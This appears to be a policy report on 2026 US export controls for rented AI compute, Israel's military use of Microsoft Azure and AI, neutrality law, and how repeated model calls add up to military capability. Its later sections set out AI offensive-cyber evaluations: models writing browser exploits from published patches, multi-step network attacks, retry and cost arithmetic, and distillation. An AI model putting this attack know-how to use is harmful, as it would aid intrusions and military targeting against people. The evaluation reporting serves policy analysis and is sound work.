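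**The threshold.** BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) implies the same figure by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned:

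12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. A B200 scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough, and Tencent's 15,000 would be about 45 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the government never enforced, would have let companies ship more than twice the new threshold without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

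**Linked data centres.** Data centres count together towards the threshold if a network lets them share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between them. Four linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company together provide about 19 million TPP, although each provides under 5 million. The rule is less clear about several small customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators can't be certain whether they must add up the compute of unrelated restricted companies.

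A supplier used to have some reason not to ask who would use its chips, because it broke the rules only if it knew of a forbidden use. Now it must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

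**Existing rentals.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it doesn't have one by then, it faces future export restrictions, even if it has applied. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the same threshold. Many contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, so operators may have to break them if BIS refuses a licence or is slow to grant one.

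BIS also maintains that some rentals needed a licence even before the new rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that an older rule applied when a restricted company used more than 50% of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS can impose every part of the new rule without a new law such as the Remote Access Security Act.

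Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to shoppers and social media users, needs no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates anything new does not qualify. Katten points out that the document is inconsistent, because its introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they too need a licence, while the rule itself exempts them.

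Shipments of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt as long as the supplier files monthly reports. They still need a licence if they rent more compute to restricted companies than the rule allows, since the data-centre part of the rule has no exception for American operators. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's own summary does not.

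### What 760 chips can train

A cluster at the threshold is large for many military purposes. ChinaTalk calls it very small, which is true for a company trying to build one of the world's best models.

Chips rarely reach their full speed in training, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. Training a model from scratch takes roughly

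operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so three months would be enough for a model with 30 billion parameters and a training text of 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figures for V3, its model of December 2024, give a similar picture. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, which would take 760 chips about five months. V3 was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out.

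The same 760 chips would take more than 50 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a plausible size for a leading model of 2025, so a company with only that many could not keep up with the leaders.

Fine-tuning needs far less compute. ChatBIT, the Llama-based military model, was trained on about 100,000 dialogue records. If each record has 1,000 tokens, that is 100 million tokens. By the formula, sixteen H100s, the number the PLA laboratory asked for, would take less than two hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens once. Sixteen H100s have about 2% of the threshold's TPP.

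The chips can also run a finished model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes if each uses four bits, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 18 chips. A customer below the threshold could run several dozen copies.

### A rule about companies and quantities

BIS justifies the rule partly on military grounds, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, but the licence requirement depends on how much computing power a customer rents, whether or not the use is military. A data centre needs a licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese online retailer for writing product descriptions, but not, at least under this rule, to rent 100 to a Chinese missile institute, even if the institute openly says what they are for. The Russian drone-swarm team that rented a graphics-processor host would also have stayed far below the threshold.

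Headquarters are also an imperfect guide, because Mali is not on the list and a contractor for its intelligence service could rent any number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, the rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this. For now, a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would be unaffected.

There is still a case for designing the rule this way, because an operator can find out who owns its customer and count the chips much more easily than it can find out what a model is for. McFaul and Bresnick argue that since the PLA adopts commercial models, a rule that slows Chinese companies should eventually slow the PLA. But that effect is delayed and uncertain, because the weights of existing models remain available and the PLA can adapt them with very few chips. The rule also burdens a great deal of civilian work to reach military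 use that may be a small share of the activity it covers. BIS will review licence applications case by case and can reduce this burden by granting them, but ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not stated what factors it will consider.

### Checking what the chips are doing

To rule out military use, a data centre would need a way to verify what its customers do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six check where the chips are, two check who the customer is, and two check how the chips are used.

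The methods for locating chips are the most advanced. In one, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective but warn that an adversary might interfere with the timing or take over the server.

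Location tests help against smuggling but do little against the misuse of rented chips, which are normally where their owners say they are. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location test while it trains a model for a customer in Beijing.

To check end use, a supplier can compare a customer's stated use for the chips with its line of business. The supplier should question a furniture company that asks for 5,000 chips to train a language model, for example. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, and a defence contractor with a civilian software business could pass it easily.

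They give a medium rating to audits of how much compute a cloud company provides to each customer. These audits suit the November rule well because the auditor can add up each customer's TPP and look for totals above 12,000,000. The audits would not show whether a customer below that amount was training a targeting model. To find out, somebody would have to examine the customer's data or test the finished model, and ordinary companies would object to an operator or a foreign government reading their trade secrets.

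The United States has tried making the chips' owners responsible for who uses them remotely. A rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026), which allows some chip sales to China, requires the buyer to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, says Nvidia gave this instruction verbally and has not confirmed it. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the remaining 49% would still be more than six times the threshold in the November rule.

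Inspectors can also visit, but a determined operator can prepare for them. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check that the machines actually run, and that accredited private auditors do some of the work because BIS has too little money and outdated technology. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

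Investigations that do begin can take years. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations and later carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police. The case had become a criminal investigation and was still open when BIS issued its rule. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

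## Armed forces as customers of foreign cloud companies

Israel's defence ministry bought storage and AI services for the army directly from Microsoft, under its own name and on a standard commercial contract. This is probably the best-documented case of an armed force openly using a foreign company's models, though Microsoft maintains that it did not know how its customer was using them.

### A war that outgrew the army's own servers

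Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent storage and computing power and can use AI models, including OpenAI's. The Israeli army started buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, two months before Hamas attacked Israel, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, which draws on records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. When the army invaded Gaza, its own systems ran out of capacity, and it turned to civilian companies for more.

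By March 2024 the Israeli army's monthly use of Azure's AI services was 64 times the pre-war level. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, put that month's peak at nearly 200 times the pre-war level. The figures probably differ because one uses a month as its baseline and the other about a week. Both baselines were low because the army had only just begun to use GPT-4. The data it stored with Microsoft only doubled, to more than 13,600 terabytes by July 2024.

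Translation made up about half of the AI use in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 accounted for about a quarter. One intelligence officer told AP that he used Azure to search large amounts of text for things like people giving each other directions. The army's own AI systems could then help turn those directions into a location. The foreign services therefore did much of the work of collecting and combining information, while Israeli systems helped choose the targets. An officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by incorrect machine translations of Arabic, though the army says someone who knows the language is supposed to check the translations.

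Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry also spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft, or about $530 an hour.

### Phone calls in a Dutch data centre

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence.

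Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep almost everyone's. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a customised area within Azure, separate from other customers, where the unit could store the calls of millions of people. According to the documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200.

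The unit went ahead with storing intelligence abroad despite a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry. The ministry said that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting the service, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law.

The table sets out what each side has said about the main points in dispute.

| Question | Microsoft | Journalists' sources | Israeli army or officials |
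|---|---|---|---|
| Did the army keep data in the Netherlands? | The defence ministry used Azure storage there; no amount given | Yes, 11,500 terabytes | Denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data |
| Was this mass surveillance of civilians? | Found evidence for "elements" of the report, without looking at the data | Yes, with the aim of storing "a million calls an hour" | The army acts within international law and under supervised contracts |
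| Did it help to plan air strikes? | No evidence of harm to people (May 2025) | Yes, according to three intelligence sources | Analysts use AI to help find targets, then examine them independently |
| Did Microsoft's leaders support it? | No; the 2021 meeting concerned data security and Nadella attended for ten minutes | Nadella backed the partnership and called it "critical" | Sariel declined to comment |

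The army's denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding about the Dutch storage. The army may be relying on a narrow reading of "working with", since a customer that rents storage can process the data itself. The claim about air strikes comes from anonymous sources. Several sources also told the reporters that the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

### Acting without reading the data

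Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025). After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the services it provided to the ministry.

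In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explains that the investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, e-mails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. Such records can show how much storage in the Netherlands a customer used and which AI services it bought, but not whose voices are on the recordings, which the press reported. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. In a proposal to Microsoft's shareholders, IPJC (2026) reasonably objects that a newspaper, rather than the company's human rights checks, found the misuse.

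Smith said only that Microsoft had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, though news reports often say that it found a breach of its terms. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms. In effect, Microsoft acted on a well-supported suspicion and left the customer to rebut it. A provider that won't read its customers' files probably can't do much more, and it relies on someone else to raise the suspicion.

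Microsoft's cut-off was narrow. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP story published by SecurityWeek, reports that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the Israeli army from shifting the work to one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The company also would not confirm that Unit 8200 was the unit affected. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision did not damage the army's operational capabilities.

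The official may well have been right, because the recordings had apparently gone. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's account that the army had hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the August story, possibly to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, the transfer would take

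8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds

or a little over a week. The unit had seven weeks between the story and Microsoft's decision. It could not take the AI services along, but other companies also sell translation and transcription.

Microsoft could see only part of the army's work, because it cannot see software that runs on a customer's own servers or what the ministry does with other cloud companies. According to the leaked records, about a third of the army's purchases were for systems isolated from the internet.

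### Departures and a final report

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after an internal inquiry into the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, and that several managers in its governance department had also left. The inquiry reportedly examined a claim that the Israeli managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

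EFF, the digital rights group, refers to reports that Microsoft had fired him, but no dismissal is confirmed. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) describes him as "stepping down" after four years and does not mention an inquiry. The National (2026) reports the departure in the same terms, along with campaigners' complaint that the company was covering up its actions.

IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the employees closest to the army, who knew the most, disclosed the least. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites the Guardian's report that the inquiry had looked into whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's final summary, published in June, does not mention loyalties or departures, but in it the company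 promises to review how it manages employees' security clearances. Clearances can matter a great deal because an employee who holds one may learn things about a customer that she is not allowed to tell her own headquarters.

The summary does not change the factual findings from September. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) highlights the company's promise of stricter checks before national security contracts. Microsoft has also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. This is perhaps the most useful change, since it could bring in the kind of information that previously reached only journalists.

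Globes reported that the ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. By some estimates, military computing units had already moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google.

### What contract terms can do

Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians and require customers to keep human oversight of AI. Such terms give a provider the right to end a service but don't specify when it should do so. They also may not apply to everyone who uses a model. OpenAI's terms barred "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, yet the Israeli army had been buying GPT-4 from Microsoft since August 2023. OpenAI told reporters that it had no partnership with the army.

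A large customer can negotiate its terms with a foreign cloud company. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion government cloud contract, and agreed to set up data centres in Israel to reduce foreign regulators' power over the data. Globes also reports that the contracts are believed to let the government collect data more freely and to make it hard for the companies to cancel unilaterally. It quotes no contract text, so this remains an industry belief. If this is correct, a strict supplier mostly loses the work to a more accommodating one.

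Human rights groups want providers to check more for themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter urging Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. The groups rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call for closer checks in conflict zones. Microsoft endorses the principles, but they are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly.

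### When the supplier or its government says no

Israel could move to another supplier within weeks, but a smaller country, or one in the middle of an attack, might not be able to. Gupta recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his satellite internet service, Starlink, in the area. During the 2026 war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld its pictures of the region at the White House's request. Users of a hosted model depend on its supplier in the same way, as allied customers of Claude found in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

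Governments can also put pressure on the supplier. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and one court temporarily blocked the government's action while another refused to suspend the label. Gupta writes that a foreign army has no such recourse. This may be slightly overstated, since a foreign ministry could presumably sue for breach of contract, but a judgment months later would not help a unit that lost its software during a battle.

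Gupta compares dependence on a hosted model with India's dependence on France for its Rafale fighters. France kept the source code, so India needs French approval to fit its own weapons. If anything, the comparison understates the dependence on a hosted model, because the model needs a connection to foreign servers to work and a Rafale can fly without one.

### Data centres in the line of fire

An army can lose its cloud services even when the supplier and the host state both want it to have them. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Cloud companies divide each region into zones that are meant to fail separately, so that customers can keep operating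 if one goes down. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took down two of the three zones in the Emirates.

Most of the visible damage was civilian. Banking and payments were among the services that failed (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Later in March, drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, and the company said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). Iran then named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate targets, according to Rest of World.

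An army can easily arrange to move its cloud work elsewhere in peacetime. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) counts more than 900 Amazon data centres in over 50 countries. But an army that spreads its work across them also puts more places at risk of attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an enemy might feel compelled to strike in neutral states far from the fighting.

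The law of armed conflict allows an attack on a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that this depends on what the specific facility is doing at the time. The identity of the company that runs it is therefore not enough to justify an attack. Some military work is physically separate from civilian work, as the Pentagon's classified data usually is. In other cases, Lawfare explains, military and civilian data are on the same machines and separated only by software, so a bomb would destroy both. The attacker must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, with little information about either.

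Just Security notes that these rules bind an aggressor and its victim equally. They do not determine whether Iran was entitled to use force in Bahrain or the Emirates at all.

### What international law asks of the host state

The law of neutrality governs relations between states at war and states that stay out of the war. Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law*, defines neutrality in terms of a conflict between two or more other states. On that definition, it is doubtful that the Netherlands had any neutral duties over Unit 8200's recordings from Gaza, since Hamas is not a state and governments disagree about whether Palestine is one. The law applies more clearly to a war like the one between the United States and Iran.

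Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not supply warships, ammunition or war material to a belligerent (a party to the war). But under Article 8 of Hague Convention V, it need not stop belligerents from using public or private telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment on its territory. CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre, reports that lawyers disagree about what this means for computer networks.

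When a model gives a belligerent something it did not already have, such as a ranked list of targets or guidance code, running the model seems closer to providing war supplies than to carrying messages, because a cable delivers only what the sender put into it. Running a model still resembles carrying messages in some ways, since text travels both ways over a public network and the provider serves other customers on the same terms. Translation is a borderline case, and pure storage fits neither comparison well.

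Under Article 7 of the same convention, a neutral state need not prevent exports of arms, or of anything else an army can use, to either side. The host state can therefore leave a private provider alone whether its model counts as a telephone line or as a munition. The classification matters much more if the state runs the model itself, perhaps on a public supercomputer, because the state is then the supplier. The line between state and private supply is less clear than it was in 1907, because governments now license most arms exports and so approve the sales.

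Article 9 requires a neutral state to apply any restriction equally to both sides, so a state that barred one belligerent's army from using models hosted on its territory would have to bar the other's. Article 3 forbids a belligerent from using a military communications station that it set up on neutral territory before the war and never opened to public messages. By analogy, a closed area that a provider has built for one army is harder to justify legally than an ordinary account on a public service, though no court has tested this.

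There is also a dispute over whether the traditional duties of neutrality still bind states. Tang describes the arguments that the UN Charter's system of collective security no longer permits mandatory neutrality and that states have stopped practising it. Either argument, if accepted, would help a government that wants to support the victim of an attack and refuse to support the attacker. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) collects the rules for computer networks proposed in legal manuals, which do not bind states.

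Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, applies whether or not a state is neutral. It makes a state responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if the helping state knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if it committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice has accepted the article as customary law. Under the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend its help to facilitate the act.

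To hold the Netherlands responsible for the surveillance, a claimant would first have to show that the surveillance was unlawful, and then that the Dutch state, rather than an American company, had assisted it. A company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if the state directs or controls that conduct or has given the company public powers. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that complicity requires some positive action, so merely allowing a data centre to operate would probably not qualify. It would also be difficult to prove that the Dutch government knew about the surveillance. It could have read the allegations from August 2025, but even Microsoft had not looked at the data. A host state that licenses a particular military use is easier to hold responsible, because it has acted and may have learned from the licence application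 what the service was for.

Microsoft seems to have worried more about ordinary European law than about any of this. IHRB reports that the company was alarmed because the servers' location exposed it to regulators under EU law, much as the Israeli Justice Ministry had predicted in 2022.

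## How repeated calls add up to military capability

When Microsoft disabled part of the Israeli army's service in September 2025, the army immediately lost some AI services but had apparently already moved its recordings elsewhere. The AI services were a *flow*, which a customer has only while the supplier provides it, whereas the recordings were a *stock*, which the customer can keep and reuse.

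A user can keep some answers, such as a working program, a file of targets or a trained model, after the account closes. Other answers, such as translated messages, meet an immediate need, and new messages require new calls. Many small calls amount to a significant military capability when the answers build up into something the user keeps, or when there are enough of them to replace a large staff. In both cases the user must also be able to tell good answers from bad ones and have the people and equipment to act on them.

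### What builds up, and what wears out

Translating a thousand separate messages is about a thousand times as useful as translating one, but the steps of a break-in can be worth far more together than separately, because each uses what the earlier ones found. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the UK's hardened test network used 73.1 million tokens, or roughly 55 million words. Hardly any of that text would have been useful alone. The model combined what it learned on different systems and built or repaired its own tools.

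Stocks lose value at very different speeds. Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to add 500 checked entries a month to a target file, and a quarter of the file goes out of date each month. The file stops growing when losses equal additions:

500 / 0.25 = 2,000 entries

If the unit then loses its account and adds nothing, half of the file is out of date in about ten weeks. If guidance software lost 2% of its value a month, it would take almost three years to lose half. These rates are invented, but the difference is realistic. A ban hurts a unit that tracks moving ships much sooner than a workshop that already has its code.

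Tools for breaking into computers can expire even faster. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to develop attacks on six recent versions of the browser with about $1,000 of compute (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Each attack stops working on a computer once it receives the update, so an attacker who wants a lasting ability has to keep producing new ones.

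Distillation is the main way to turn repeated calls to a hosted model into a lasting ability to answer new questions, because the user trains its own model on the hosted model's outputs.

### What a usable answer costs

Suppose a call costs *c*, checking its answer costs *h*, and a fraction *p* of the answers are usable. The user needs 1/*p* calls on average to get one usable answer, and has to pay for and check all of them:

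cost per usable answer = (c + h) / p

If a call costs $1, checking the answer costs $20 and one answer in ten is usable, each usable answer costs an average of ($1 + $20) / 0.1 = $210. The provider receives $10 of that, and the other $200 pays the people who check the answers. At $50 an hour, they would have 24 minutes for each check.

| Change from this starting point | Cost per usable answer |
|---|---|
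| None | $210 |
| Calls become free | $200 |
| Half of the answers are usable | $42 |
| A program tests every answer for 10 cents and removes 90% of the bad ones; people check the rest | $49 |
| The program's test is good enough to replace people | $11 |

In the fourth row, 10 of 100 answers are good and 90 are bad. The program passes the 10 good ones and nine of the bad ones, so people check 19 instead of 100. The calls cost $100, the program $10 and the people $380, which makes $490 for 10 usable answers.

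Checking also limits speed. Five people who each check 20 answers a day can check 100 in total, of which 10 are usable, even if the model can write 100 answers in a minute. A model that produces a higher share of usable answers therefore helps them more than a faster one.

Military tasks differ greatly in how easily software can check the results. A program can test whether a stolen password works, and a simulator can test drone code before a real flight. In Anthropic's drone tests, Opus 5 was the only model that wrote its own small physics simulation of the drone and tried its code there before using up a test flight. Anthropic thinks this may be the most important reason why it did best. The weapons cell in Yemen also had a simulator, but its rocket test apparently failed anyway, so an automatic check can replace a real one only as far as the simulation is accurate. No comparable program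 can determine whether a building is still a barracks, so a person has to look, preferably at a recent picture.

Published figures for both *c* and *h* in the same task are rare. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports both for one of Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Zhipu's model. The model combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. At $60 an hour, that attention would have cost $20, about the same as the model. These figures cover one success and don't include any failures that came before it.

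The formula doesn't include the harm from a bad answer that passes the check. A user who doesn't care about that harm can skip the check and pay only for the calls, so careless targeting is much cheaper than careful targeting.

### Trying again

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that failing one doesn't change the chance of succeeding on the next. In that case, with *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and 22 give 90%, so cheap calls can make up for an unreliable model.

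Repeated attempts often aren't independent. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether models can write attacks on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, which fits ten attempts at each flaw. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, a user who tried ten times on one flaw would succeed at least once 73% of the time. But the model would also score 50 out of 410 if it solved five of the flaws every time and the other 36 never, and then ten attempts at a randomly chosen flaw would still succeed only 12% of the time. Both cases give the same total, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

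A test by the Israeli company A Security gives a better idea of what repetition adds, because it ran each model three times on the same simulated websites, with 14 planted flaws apiece. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws (13 of 14) in every run but never found the last one, so it apparently missed the same flaw each time. If its misses had been random, the chance of missing the same flaw in all three runs would have been 1 in 196. GLM-5.3 found only 86% in each run, but it missed different flaws and had found them all after three runs. Repetition was therefore useful with GLM-5.3 and almost useless with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek found more in any single run.

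A failed attempt can also make later ones harder. Defenders who notice a first break-in attempt may fix the vulnerability it targeted, and a provider may ban the account. A failed rocket test uses up a rocket. Repetition works best for an attacker who can choose among many targets and doesn't mind which one is breached, though even then an attack that fails on one target may fail on others that use the same software.

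Repeated calls do not help when a model has no chance of succeeding at a task. No model in Anthropic's drone tests solved the hardest navigation setting, and more calls of the same kind would probably not have changed that.

### What the same user could do with an open-weight model

A hosted model adds to military capability only what its user could not get another way. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model run on the user's own or rented machines.

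In a preliminary assessment in July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, averaged 11 steps. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 software flaws, the leading closed models gained full control of the software they attacked for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

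By the repetition formula, a user of Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of getting through this network at least once, and a user of the best closed models would need two or three. The figure of 22 is very uncertain because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%. The real number could be as low as four or as high as several hundred. The network also contained a planted route and had no defenders, whereas each attempt on a real network would risk detection.

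A small difference in reliability can produce a gap of this size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model that succeeded at 99% of steps would complete about 72% of attacks, while one that succeeded at 93% would complete about 10%. Models can often recover from mistakes, so errors lower the completion rate less than this calculation implies. Even so, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also points to reliability. It attributes Kimi K3's gap less to missing security knowledge than to trouble keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks.

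Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), and newer open-weight models have done better.

| Test, all in 2026 | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network, July | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Best two: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
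| Multi-stage attacks, run by Irregular, October | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |
| Two simulated companies, run by Vals AI, November | DeepSeek: 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |

The near-tie in September is weaker evidence than it looks. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, whereas the two governments' institutes had seen leading closed models take full control in about half of the same benchmark's tasks. The two tests evidently used different conditions, and Anthropic's harder ones may have hidden a difference between the models. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, notes that Irregular's scenarios were not identical for its two models either. Irregular also counted a scenario as complete if GLM-5.3 managed it at least once. But the gap between three out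 of 13 and nine out of ten is too wide for these differences alone to explain.

In the Vals AI test, most of the difference between OpenAI's model and DeepSeek came from the harder scenario, in which the model had to break into one company to reach another. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report of a WIRED story, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives there and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so the price of one OpenAI attempt buys at least five with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help when DeepSeek fails by chance, but not when it is unable to complete an objective.

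Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part, puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and puts the same model six to seven months behind. These estimates are close, given how rough the method is. They predate December's result on the UK's hardened network, where the newest closed models succeeded every time and no published run shows an open-weight model getting through.

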